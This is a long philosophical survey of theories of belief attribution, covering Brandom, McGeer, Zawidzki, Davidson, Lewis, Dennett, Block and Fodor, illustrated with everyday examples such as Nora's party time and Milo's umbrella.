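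Both reports are useful. A guest with a nut allergy who is about to ask Nora for advice needs to hear that Nora is wrong about the almond cake. Someone who wonders why Nora is offering that guest a slice needs the report in Nora's own terms. If Nora has also said that Vera's almond cake is full of nuts, her brother can truly report, in his terms, that she believes of one cake both that it contains nuts and that it doesn't. But that report explains her actions poorly, because she hasn't realised that there is only one cake.

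The score changes when her brother says, "That's Vera's almond cake." Nora now has to attribute this claim to him and recognize that it conflicts with hers. She can ask how he knows, appeal to the host, or withdraw what she said. If she accepts that it is the almond cake but still maintains that it has no nuts, her brother will no longer count her as entitled to either claim.

For Brandom, words such as "believes" let people put into words what they already do when they keep score. Someone who says that Nora *knows* something attributes a commitment to her, counts her as entitled to it, and endorses the claim himself. Nora's brother attributes the commitment and counts her as entitled to it, but doesn't endorse the claim.

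The notion of commitment needs more explanation, though. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues, against Brandom, that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. There are good reasons to distrust the analogy. We normally assume that a person is permitted to do what she is obliged to do, but a speaker can easily be committed to a claim she isn't entitled to make. Nor is entitlement to a claim just the absence of commitment to its opposite. Someone who has never considered how many fish are in a lake isn't committed to denying that there are exactly nine hundred, but that doesn't entitle her to say that there are.

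If Laurier is right, Brandom could still say that people keep track of what others have asserted and what follows from it. But he would find it harder to explain what being committed involves beyond accepting a claim and its consequences. If accepting a claim means believing it, he has explained belief in terms of belief.

People also have far more commitments than beliefs, in the ordinary sense of "belief". A student who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to every theorem that follows from them, including some she will never hear of and a few she would confidently deny. Brandom accepts that "belief" can mean either what someone acknowledges or everything she is committed to. Most attributions concern what someone acknowledges, so a full score of her commitments would be a poor guide to what she thinks, though it would show what others can hold her to.

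### Regulating one another

Victoria McGeer gives commitments a larger role in shaping behaviour. She describes folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as regulative. In her view, people use it to predict one another's behaviour, but they also learn from childhood to behave in ways that others can make sense of, and they correct those who don't.

A spectator at a chess game can predict that a bishop will move diagonally without knowing anything about the players' brains, because both players have learned the rules and would object if anyone broke them. Similarly, when Nora says that she thinks the train is the quickest way into town, her friends expect her to take it when she is in a hurry. If she drives, they may ask why. She can give a reason, change her mind, or start taking the train. Her statement about herself becomes truer partly because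 she and her friends treat it as something she should live up to.

In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tad Zawidzki extends this idea to human social life in general. According to Tooming's *Mental State Attribution for Interactionism* (2016), Zawidzki thinks that imitation, teaching, shared norms and language have made people alike enough that they can usually anticipate one another without thinking about beliefs. Following Brandom, he connects attributions of belief with the commitments people take on when they promise or assert things. People who break these commitments lose standing with others. When someone persistently breaks them, others begin to ask what she really thinks, and a good answer may restore her standing.

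In Zawidzki's example, a hunter reports that there is prey to the north, but his companions go there and find none. The hunter can defend himself by saying that he believed there was prey there. His report is still false, but his companions may now treat him as someone who made a mistake rather than someone who tried to mislead them.

### Could the hunter do without belief?

Tooming objects that people can often excuse behaviour by simpler means. He discusses Zawidzki together with Kristin Andrews and Daniel Hutto, who also think that people need to attribute beliefs and desires mainly when someone's behaviour is strange or breaks a norm. As with Gauker's account, Tooming asks why a community would introduce the concept of belief. If its members could already excuse one another without the concept, a need for excuses doesn't explain why they would invent it.

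One simpler means is to appeal to another norm. In an example from Andrews, a man shouts obscenities at a girl in the street. His colleague could make sense of this by asking what the man believes about her, or by citing a norm, perhaps a terrible one, that permits such shouting in certain circumstances. Tooming grants that this will not help the hunter, at least if sincere assertions have to be true. A norm that let people assert whatever they believed would excuse him, but that norm is itself stated in terms of belief.

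The hunter could instead appeal to his evidence, saying that there were fresh tracks leading north, which usually means prey is near. Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, in which case his excuse would implicitly refer to his mental states. Tooming replies that a community without the concept of belief could still recognise tracks as signs of prey, and this seems right.

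He also considers explanations that place one action inside a larger one, which the philosopher Michael Thompson calls "naive" explanations. For example, we can explain that a man is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, without mentioning what he thinks about eggs. The hunter could similarly say that he was telling the others where the prey was, given the signs he had. As Tooming admits, it is then mainly the signs that excuse him, so this explanation adds little to the appeal to evidence.

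The appeal to evidence works well when there were fresh tracks and the hunter saw them, but less well in other cases. Suppose the tracks were a week old and he took them for fresh ones. Then there was no good sign of prey to the north, and his excuse is that the tracks seemed fresh to him. Or suppose there were fresh tracks, but he never noticed them and sent his companions north as a joke. Then the tracks don't excuse him. His companions could perhaps deal with the joke by finding out what he had seen, which is a fairly public matter. To deal with the misread tracks, they have to consider how he took things to be, and it is hard to see how they could do that without something very like the concept of belief.

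Tooming claims only to have weakened the motivation for the view that people attribute beliefs mainly to justify behaviour, not to have refuted it. Even this holds mainly for cases in which the facts supply the excuse. His own proposal also faces the objection he raises against Zawidzki, that a simpler alternative would do the job. He suggests that people introduced the concept of belief in order to treat someone as if she had asserted something she never asserted, and he bets that nothing else would serve this purpose. But a community that already talked about assertions could say that she had "as good as said" it.

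A simpler difficulty is that many attributions excuse nobody. If Nora buys milk because she wants some and thinks the shop sells it, she has broken no norm. Zawidzki can answer that people first needed to attribute beliefs in awkward cases and later extended the practice to ordinary ones. That would explain Nora's case, but it makes his view mostly a claim about how the practice began. McGeer doesn't need such a claim, because people may hold one another to what they say regardless of why they first started talking about beliefs.

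### Where the commitment views leave Gauker

When Nora's brother says, "She thinks it starts at four," Gauker takes him to be speaking for her, whereas Brandom takes him to be asserting, on his own behalf, that Nora is committed to the claim that the party starts at four. On Brandom's view, nobody asserts that claim itself. McGeer and Zawidzki add that he may be holding Nora to the claim, or defending her for acting on it, but he can do both without asserting it for her.

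This makes it easier to explain the sentences with "if" and "not" that caused trouble for Gauker, since a speaker can use them to suppose or deny that Nora has a certain commitment. Brandom can also explain why a friend answers, "No, five." Once Nora's claim is part of the score, anyone may challenge it, no matter who reported it.

The commitment views still require a kind of stance, since the attributor must treat the subject as someone who can owe reasons for what she says. For Brandom, the score also depends on who keeps it, at least when an attributor works out what follows from someone's claims. He insists that scorekeepers can be wrong, but they can correct a score only by keeping another score.

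### Beliefs that nobody voices

When someone speaks, a scorekeeper has an obvious reason to record a commitment, but many beliefs are never spoken, as with Gauker's silent witness. If Nora notices the dog eyeing a cake and silently moves the cake to a high shelf, her brother can say she thinks the dog might eat it. Brandom can account for this because he treats actions, too, as moves that need reasons. Her brother could ask why she moved the cake, and "The dog might eat it" would be a good answer. When her brother attributes this belief to her, he credits her with the claim that would justify what she did.

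A belief is harder to explain in this way if the believer does nothing with it. Suppose Nora glimpses a fox at the end of the garden, goes back to her conversation and never mentions it. She surely believes there was a fox in the garden, but she has neither said nor done anything for which the fox would be a reason. A scorekeeper could appeal to what she would acknowledge if someone asked, but that doesn't work for Harry, who would say nothing about tech stocks.

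Brandom could reply that Harry is still answerable to himself. If he sells his tech stocks for no reason while still thinking they are good investments, he goes wrong by his own standards, even if nobody else finds out. This is plausible, but it changes what commitment means. At first, a commitment was something a speaker undertook in front of others, who could demand that she defend it. Now it is whatever Harry has to take into account in his own reasoning, which is hard to distinguish from what he believes.

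### Saying one thing and doing another

Tooming mentions people who say that all races are equal but tend to discriminate against people of other races. Suppose a manager sincerely says this and regularly rejects good applicants who aren't white. The commitment views explain much of how her colleagues respond. Because she has committed herself to equality, they can ask her to justify each rejection without first finding out what is going on in her mind. On McGeer's view, they can also urge her to become the person she says she is.

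If the colleagues conclude that she doesn't really think all races are equal, they damage her standing rather than restore it. Tooming observes that belief attributions often do such damage, and that people sometimes make them for that purpose. Attributions can therefore help enforce norms by exposing people as well as by excusing them, and Zawidzki's emphasis on restoring standing captures only part of this.

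Her colleagues can't yet answer their question from the score. It contains her commitment to equality, because she professed it, and perhaps a conflicting commitment that would make sense of her rejections. They may want to know which of these is her belief, especially if they have to decide whether she should keep reading applications.

The problem is more serious when the hunter lies. If he knew that the herd was to the south and sent his companions north to keep it for himself, he is fully committed to there being prey to the north, because he said so and they can hold him to it. But he doesn't believe it. A scorekeeper must therefore distinguish between what people have to answer for because they said it and what guides their own choices, and only the latter is belief in the ordinary sense. Brandom can reply that the hunter's conduct also commits him to the herd's being to the south,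 but then the scorekeeper has to record both commitments. To decide which one to call his belief, his companions have to consider which makes better sense of everything he says and does.

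## Attribution as interpretation

Interpretivists hold that all attribution is like the companions' attempt to make sense of the hunter, and that a person believes whatever the best interpretation of her includes. When Nora's brother says, "She thinks it starts at four," he speaks in his own name and offers part of an interpretation. He is right if the best interpretation of everything Nora says and does includes that belief. Unlike Gauker, interpretivists offer a general rule for when an attribution is correct, but they must explain what makes one interpretation better than another.

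### Interpreting a stranger

Nora's brother speaks her language and knows a great deal about her. In his 1973 article *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without such knowledge. His interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker accepts as true but doesn't know what they mean.

Suppose a linguist is staying with an old man called Milo, whose language she has never heard before. One wet morning he looks out of the window, says "Tavo" and takes an umbrella with him. The next morning is bright. He looks out, doesn't say "Tavo" and leaves the umbrella behind. The linguist considers two interpretations:

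| | Rain interpretation | Sun interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What "Tavo" means | It is raining. | The sun is shining. |
| What Milo believes on the wet morning | It is raining. | The sun is shining. |
| What he believes on the bright morning | It isn't raining. | The sun isn't shining. |
| What he wants | To stay dry | To stay in the shade |

Both interpretations fit everything Milo has said and done. On either one, he says "Tavo" only when he believes what it means, and he takes the umbrella only when he expects to need it. But on the sun interpretation he is wrong about the weather on both mornings, although he was looking straight at it. This is a good reason to prefer the rain interpretation.

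Philosophers call the rule behind this choice the principle of charity. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, an article that shares its title with Davidson's, quotes Davidson as seeking a theory that finds the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The linguist has little choice but to be charitable, because if she allowed that Milo might be wrong about everything, she could not work out what his words mean from anything he said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence, which roughly means finding a speaker's beliefs consistent with one another and mostly true of his surroundings. Coherence alone would not help her interpret Milo, because his beliefs about the weather could be consistent and still false.

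Charity can also mislead an interpreter who only counts how many beliefs are true. On the third morning it is dry, but a neighbour's hose has sprayed the window. Milo looks at the wet glass, says "Tavo" and takes his umbrella. If "Tavo" meant "There is water on the window", he would have been right all three times, but that belief would have given him no reason to take an umbrella. The rain interpretation makes him wrong once but explains why he took it.

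Lewis states both considerations as principles. His principle of rationalization requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to a person give him good reasons for what he does. Under his improved principle of charity, we should attribute to the person the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence. There should be some way of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from his evidence to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. There should likewise be some set of basic values that would yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly his when combined with his. Lewis requires only an approximate match because upbringing affects how people reason and what they value, as when someone has learned to like raw eel.

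### Solving for belief, desire and meaning together

The linguist cannot infer Milo's beliefs from his choices without knowing what he wants. Let *p* be how likely he thinks rain is, *w* how much he would mind getting wet, and *c* how much he minds carrying an umbrella. If he is rational, he takes the umbrella when *p* × *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1, he will take it if he thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and mildly dislikes getting wet (*w* = 2), since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. He will also take it if he thinks rain is only 20 per cent likely but hates getting wet (*w* = 8), since 0.2 × 8 is also 1.6. Davidson makes the general point that a choice is the product of how we value its possible consequences and how likely we think they are.

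Decision theorists separate beliefs from desires by looking at more choices. They could let Milo choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If he prefers to bet on rain, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely, however much he wants the prize, as long as he would enjoy it equally in any weather. If a person's preferences over many such options are consistent in certain ways, theorists can derive both how likely he thinks various things are and how much he wants them.

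But the linguist can't offer Milo this bet, because she doesn't know how to say "if it rains tomorrow" in his language. To find out, she could look at which sentences he accepts, but that depends on both what he believes and what the sentences mean. Davidson takes up this difficulty in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). The interpreter's evidence can't include detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so she has to interpret his utterances and specify some of his beliefs at the same time.

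Lewis thinks Davidson's procedure relies too much on the sentences people accept and too little on their other behaviour, which bears on their beliefs as well as their desires. He would first find the beliefs and desires that best rationalize everything a person does, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. He would then assign meanings to the person's sentences, choosing meanings on which speakers generally try to say what is true and expect others to do the same, and which follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.

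Milo's umbrella supports Lewis, since it settled a question about a word that charity alone might have got wrong. But some desires are hard to attribute without relying on speech. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody would attribute this desire to a customer who hadn't ordered the meal. Lewis could reply that in a restaurant the sounds used to order that meal reliably bring it, so someone who makes them probably wants it. He also accepts that one may have to solve for everything at once, which he says would be "no great defeat" because he isn't proposing a practical method.

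### Three ways of predicting what something will do

Dennett starts from a more familiar activity, predicting what other people will do. People do this constantly and usually succeed, and he asks what they have to assume to do it. He distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do using its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook does this roughly when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks or is filled with liquid helium, and one then has to return to the physical stance.

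Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicting that it will do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Dennett's starting rule is to attribute to the agent belief in all the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. The explanation of Nora's mistake about when the party starts, for example, includes her true beliefs that she received an invitation, that it came from the hosts and that hosts generally know when their own parties begin.

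This strategy rarely picks out one exact action, but it rules out many. In a typical chess position, a player can make dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Someone who treats the player as a rational agent trying to win can ignore the rest.

Dennett then makes what he calls a "perverse claim", that all there is to being a true believer is being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance. On this view, for such a system to believe a particular proposition is just for the most predictive interpretation of it to include that belief.

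This claim seems to count far too many things as having beliefs. We could attribute to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up its beliefs and desires to fit. But Martians who could calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street, an example Dennett takes from Robert Nozick, would also know in advance what people there will do. If a lectern has no beliefs because nobody needs the intentional stance to predict it, then perhaps people would have none from the Martians' point of view.

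### Patterns that an observer can miss

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed that order with countless other movements or words, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Without seeing what all these ways of ordering have in common, the Martians wouldn't understand why that effect followed. Dennett says that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

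In a later paper, *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account of such patterns. His example is a rectangle of 900 dots, each black or white. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, a much shorter description will do. If nine dots break the rule, ten bits are enough to identify each one, so the description needs about ninety bits plus a short statement of the rule. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

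He applies this to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and any other square will be off. In principle, one could arrange about ten trillion squares into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict what happens by calculating every square through hundreds of thousands of steps. But someone who realised the arrangement was playing chess could predict much the same thing by asking which move was best for White.

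The example works because the physical facts are all in view and perfectly predictable, yet an observer could know all of them and still not notice the chess. It doesn't show that people's beliefs are patterns of this sort, and Dennett claims only that a parallel view of beliefs is quite possibly right. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, Gładziejewski (2025) connects Dennett's idea with recent cognitive science, arguing that people extract real patterns from what they sense when they learn models of their surroundings. That would help explain why people so readily see one another as having beliefs, though they can also see patterns that aren't there, as astrologers do.

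The test also helps with thermostats, which many critics regard as an embarrassment for Dennett. He grants a thermostat a handful of beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but emphasises how little they amount to. The same mechanism attached to a float in a water tank would regulate the water level just as well, so nothing about the device makes its states concern heat in particular. If engineers enabled it to recognise shivering people, understand a remark about the cold and buy its own fuel, very few other situations would suit it, and it would make more sense to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room. Dennett thinks there is no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

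A critic can accept that belief comes in degrees and still deny that an ordinary thermostat has any beliefs, and Dennett's test suggests that this is nearly right. The rule "It turns the boiler on below twenty degrees" predicts everything that attributing beliefs and desires to the thermostat would, and it is at least as short and easy to use. We lose almost nothing by giving up the intentional stance towards thermostats, but without it we could predict hardly anything that people do.

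### Whether anyone has to interpret

Interpretivism has practical, ideal and constitutive versions, which differ on whether attribution requires a stance.

On the practical version, interpreting people as rational is simply how we find out what they believe. Dennett says it is the only method we know at present, though there may be others one day. Someone who holds only this version accepts claim (a), that attributors must take a certain attitude to the subject, but only until we find a better method. She can reject claim (b), that attributions are true only relative to such an attitude.

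On the ideal version, a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to her. If so, (a) and the weaker form of (b) are true, since the truth of an attribution depends on what someone taking up the stance would conclude, even if nobody actually takes it up. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes this version to both Dennett and Davidson, quoting Davidson's remark that what "a fully informed interpreter could know" about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn.

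On the constitutive version, the principles of interpretation define what beliefs and desires are, and the facts about a person settle which beliefs and desires satisfy those principles. Lewis holds this version. He says his real question about Karl's beliefs is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. The interpreter is only a device for presenting the question, so Byrne doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist. On this version (b) is false, because no one's attitude, actual or imagined, makes the attribution true. (a) doesn't follow either, though anyone who understands what a belief is will expect believers to be more or less rational.

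None of these versions implies (c), that the subject must be able to communicate. Davidson accepts (c) for further reasons.

The ideal version has trouble with beliefs that make no difference to what a person does. Byrne imagines someone who notices a rabbit on a walk, shows no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. Nora's glimpse of the fox was similar. An interpreter who knew only what she actually did would miss her belief, though she would have mentioned the fox if a neighbour had come round a minute later looking for whatever had killed his hens.

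Byrne considers telling the interpreter everything that the subject would have done in other circumstances. He objects that real interpreters, such as friends and anthropologists, never have such knowledge. An interpreter who had it would be so unlike them that our ordinary practice could no longer support the claim that she would always be right. The objection doesn't affect the constitutive version, because Lewis counts facts about what would have happened among the physical facts and doesn't need to suppose that anyone could know them all.

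Ideal interpreters can also change the beliefs they are supposed to discover. Byrne describes a believer who has overwhelming evidence that nobody is observing him and who would notice at once if somebody were. He believes that he is unobserved, but any interpreter who came close enough to discover this would destroy the belief. A definition of belief should cover even far-fetched cases like this one.

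Davidson later made a claim that is in none of the three versions. According to Byrne, he argued in 1992 that nobody could meet all the conditions for being interpretable without having been interpreted. When a child says "table", the causes of her utterance include the table, the light it reflects and the stimulation of her eyes. Davidson thought that only a second person responding to the same table could determine that her word is about the table. Byrne calls this conclusion "truly extraordinary". He points out that, if it were true of each word separately, there would be no fact about what a person means by "chair" until somebody overheard him say it. Davidson can avoid this result if some past interaction with other people is enough. The castaway, whom nobody now interprets, could then keep his beliefs, but if he had grown up alone he would never have had any. It is hard to see why a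 man who finds his way back to the same spring every day would have no beliefs just because he grew up alone.

The charge of circularity also affects the versions differently. An interpreter who attributes a belief to someone presumably believes that the person has it. If having a belief consists in what an interpreter would believe, we have explained belief in terms of belief. An interpretivist may answer that she never meant to reduce belief to something else. Byrne compares this position to the claim that an act is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good, which can be true and informative even though "good" appears on both sides. But he adds that such a claim doesn't tell us what goodness, or belief, consists in.

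Lewis avoids this problem by leaving the interpreter out. His principle of charity may seem to retain some of the problem, because it compares Karl's beliefs with our own. He anticipates the objection that what Karl ought to believe is then only our opinion, and replies by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. This is a fair answer, because when we say that Karl ought to have concluded that it was raining, we use our judgement that wet streets are evidence of rain, but we don't claim that our judgement makes them evidence of it.

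### When two interpretations fit equally well

Two interpretations might remain even after an interpreter has applied every principle to all the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this as an unavoidable result of Davidson's approach. Davidson didn't find it alarming. Dennett quotes him comparing rival interpretations to temperature scales. The air can be at both 32°F and 0°C without contradiction, and this gives us no reason to doubt that temperature is real.

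Dennett thinks the comparison understates the problem, because the two scales never lead to different predictions. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well, and both accept that they will sometimes be wrong. They sometimes disagree about what she will do next, perhaps even about whether she will kill herself, and each may be right on some of these occasions. Dennett holds that if nothing about their successes and failures would help either of them improve his interpretation, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes and wants.

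This is easy to accept when the question is whether Ella would rather have steak or lobster, but much harder when it is whether she intends to kill herself. Dennett admits that in the last moments before she acted, the evidence would favour Brown. He replies that Jones could treat this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown does with the lobster. But people who care about Ella want to know what she intends now, not which interpretation has the best average record. If examining her more closely would tell them, they have reason to think there is something to find out.

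Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. A compulsive thief has confused desires, and no interpretation of him satisfies all the principles perfectly, so several imperfect ones may be equally good. But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly and still differ about what someone believes. He says a proof that this could happen under the principles we have would only show that we hadn't yet found them all. He is right to call this a credo, since one could save almost any definition by promising to add to it.

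In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams tries to supply what is missing by defending a descendant of Lewis's view. He argues that far too many interpretations make a person's beliefs, desires and choices consistent, as the sun interpretation did for Milo. On his view, the correct one makes her most reasonable in a fuller sense, which includes responding well to her evidence and caring about things worth caring about. Williams takes what she perceives and does as given, and explains these separately by the functions of her perceptual and motor states. His theory therefore needs no interpreter whose own beliefs would have to be explained first. It does depend on facts about what is reasonable, and where there are none, there will be no facts about what she believes either.

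Ties over large matters are probably rare. Dennett compares interpretation to breaking a code, where a longer text makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. People do and say so much that a rival interpretation of someone's whole life would be very hard to construct. If there are ties, Lewis (1983) suggests in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that we can attribute only what all the best interpretations have in common. Nora would then believe that the party starts at four only if every one of them included that belief.

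### A machine with every answer stored

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that seems to pass any test of conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster and that the only intelligence involved is its programmers'. He was writing about intelligence, but the objection applies equally to belief. Treating the machine as a rational agent would help a tester predict its answers, so it seems to be a believer on Dennett's definition.

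One reply is that nobody could build a machine that converses from a complete table of answers. If a tester had just a hundred sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation in which she took twenty turns could go 10<sup>40</sup> ways. Dennett makes a similar point about engineers trying to build systems with more abilities. A ten per cent increase in what a system has to deal with tends to make it many times more complex inside. He infers that human brains, which are finite and fast, must represent things in some compact and flexible way. This is good reason to think that anything we actually meet that converses well isn't using a complete table. But Dennett offers an account of all there is to being a believer, so it has to give the right result for machines that could exist as well as for those that do.

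An interpretivist could instead accept that the machine has beliefs. Byrne discusses a related example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do in response to any stimulation after any past history. Peacocke thinks the body is only a marionette and has no beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable and suspects that the Martian details mislead us. He says that if the computer were small enough to fit inside the body's head, its distance from the body would no longer influence our verdict. That may be true, but the computer would still use the list, which is what many people find disturbing about the case.

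Byrne also notes that interpretivists don't have to be behaviourists. They can let an ideal interpreter know any inner facts that would rule out belief, for example that someone is a hollow shell under remote control. They then need to explain why those facts rule it out. The natural explanation is that the machine produces its answers in the wrong way, because it never uses one belief to arrive at another.

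Lewis had moved in this direction by 1983. He considers a model of pocket calculator in which a certain physical state is the state of having a particular number in register 17, because of what that state normally does. In a defective calculator of that model, the state does something else, but we would still say that the calculator has that number in the register. Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that amounts to this belief in other people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include it. Lewis therefore looks for the best interpretation of Karl's whole kind, and he thinks it should identify at least some beliefs and desires with physical states.

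On this view, what a person believes depends partly on what goes on inside her and partly on what such states usually do in others like her. If the states must also combine as beliefs and desires do in people, the stored-table machine probably has no beliefs, since it only moves from one entry to the next. Lewis calls the resulting theory broadly functionalist.

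## Attribution as a report of inner states or dispositions

If Karl's belief that he is a fool is a state inside him, together with what such states usually do, he has it whether or not anyone interprets him or speaks for him. Nora would have left home at half past three even if nobody had ever wondered what she believed. Functionalists, representationalists and dispositionalists disagree about what feature of her made her leave then rather than at half past four, but they agree that her brother is reporting a fact about her when he says, "She thinks it starts at four."

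This view easily explains several things that Gauker has difficulty explaining. Reports can occur after "if" and "not" without any special treatment, as in "If the brakes are worn, the car will skid." The view also implies that Nora's brother can give her answer when she is away because she has one. But its defenders have to say what the reported fact is without using the word "believes" again.

### Defining several states at once

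Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces his method with a detective who tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they learn from the story what the names mean, since each refers to whoever did the things the story says that person did. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, it follows that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

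Lewis thinks words for mental states work in the same way. Here is a very small theory of why people drink:

1. Going without water for hours tends to cause thirst.
2. A glass of water in front of a person's open eyes, in good light, tends to cause the belief that there is water there.
3. Thirst and the belief that there is water there together tend to cause drinking.

Suppose we already understand every expression here except "thirst" and "the belief that there is water there". We can't define thirst first, because the third sentence also mentions the belief, and we can't define the belief first, because the same sentence mentions thirst. Lewis avoids the circle by replacing both terms with variables at once. There are states *x* and *y* such that:

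1. Going without water for hours tends to cause *x*.
2. A glass of water in front of a person's open eyes, in good light, tends to cause *y*.
3. *x* and *y* together tend to cause drinking.

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. If T(*x*, *y*) abbreviates the three numbered lines, the Ramsey sentence is ∃*x*∃*y* T(*x*, *y*), which contains no mental words. Thirst and the belief are then the *x* and the *y* in the only pair of states for which T(*x*, *y*) is true.

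Physiologists might discover that going without water puts one group of brain cells into state A, that the sight of the glass puts another group into state B, and that A and B together start the movements of drinking. If no other pair of states does this, A is thirst and B is the belief. Nora's brother can talk about these states without knowing any physiology, just as a householder can talk about whoever broke his window without knowing who it was. Lewis had already argued in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) that a report of an experience and a report of a neural state can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning.

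The small theory is too simple to define anything. Going without water also causes a dry mouth, and if a dry mouth and the sight of the glass together tend to cause drinking, two pairs of states fit the theory. "Thirst" would then name nothing, much as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. The theory also leaves out other beliefs, such as the belief that the water is poisoned. Lewis would therefore add all the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, and he requires only that most of them be true. He doesn't need a separate platitude for every belief, because he treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, as temperature relates objects to numbers. One platitude might be that anyone who believes one thing, and believes that a second follows from it, tends to believe the second.

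Lewis knows that nobody ever invented common-sense psychology in this way. He borrows Sellars's story about Jones, which he calls a good myth if our mental words mean what they would have meant had the story been true. His evidence that they do is that the platitudes sound almost true by definition, as they would if they defined the words in them. He admits that he hasn't tested this hypothesis. The evidence is weak because interpretivists, who regard many of the platitudes as rules for interpreting people, would also expect them to sound like definitions.

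The method does show how a simple attribution can explain an action. "She thought it started at four" explains why Nora left when she did, even though it states no law of nature. On Lewis's account, the attribution is true only if she is in a state that occupies the role of belief, and a state can occupy that role only if it is lawfully connected with behaviour.

### Roles from common sense and roles from psychology

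Lewis takes the roles that define belief from what everyone knows. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, would instead take them from psychologists' generalizations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On their view, scientists have to discover what belief is, much as chemists had to discover what gold is.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same discovery. Suppose psychologists found that people at first believe everything they read and reject some of it a moment later. If common sense defines belief, the finding would be evidence that nothing fits the definition perfectly, although Lewis allows a few platitudes to be false. If psychology defines belief, we would have learned something surprising about it.

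But roles taken from psychology may be too specific to humans. If Martians kept track of their water holes with a memory unlike ours, most people would still say that they had beliefs about where the water was. Lewis can agree, because he allows different states to occupy the same role in different species. Philosophers who base their theory on how human memory works may have to deny that the Martians have beliefs, or find a more general role that their memory and ours share.

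### Sentences in the head

Neither approach settles what sort of thing plays the role of belief. Jerry Fodor thought it was something like a sentence. Fodor (1980) describes propositional attitudes as relations between organisms and mental representations. On his language of thought hypothesis, these representations have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a person's belief that whales are mammals is a "token", or particular occurrence, of a mental representation with that meaning. Philosophers generally assume that such tokens are in the brain.

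Having the token isn't enough for belief, since someone who merely hopes that the party starts at four would have a token with the same meaning as Nora's. Roughly, the token is a belief if the person can use it as a premise in reasoning and it guides what she does to get what she wants. Philosophers often say that a sentence with this role is in the person's "belief box". Representationalists therefore usually rely on some form of functionalism to distinguish belief from other attitudes.

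Fodor also holds that mental processes respond only to the form of these representations. A clerk who can't read Hungarian can still sort Hungarian documents by the shapes of the words at the top. Similarly, a process in the brain could take tokens of the form "If P, then Q" and "P" and produce a token of "Q", whatever the sentences are about. This would naturally explain opacity. Oedipus may have had two inner names for Jocasta, one for the woman he wanted to marry and one for his mother. Since nothing in their form connected them, his thoughts about the marriage never led to thoughts about his mother.

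A representationalist must also explain how inner symbols get their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes an approach that starts from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. But a fox in poor light may cause the same symbol. If the symbol meant whatever caused it, it would mean "dog or fox in poor light", and someone who took the fox for a dog would not be mistaken.

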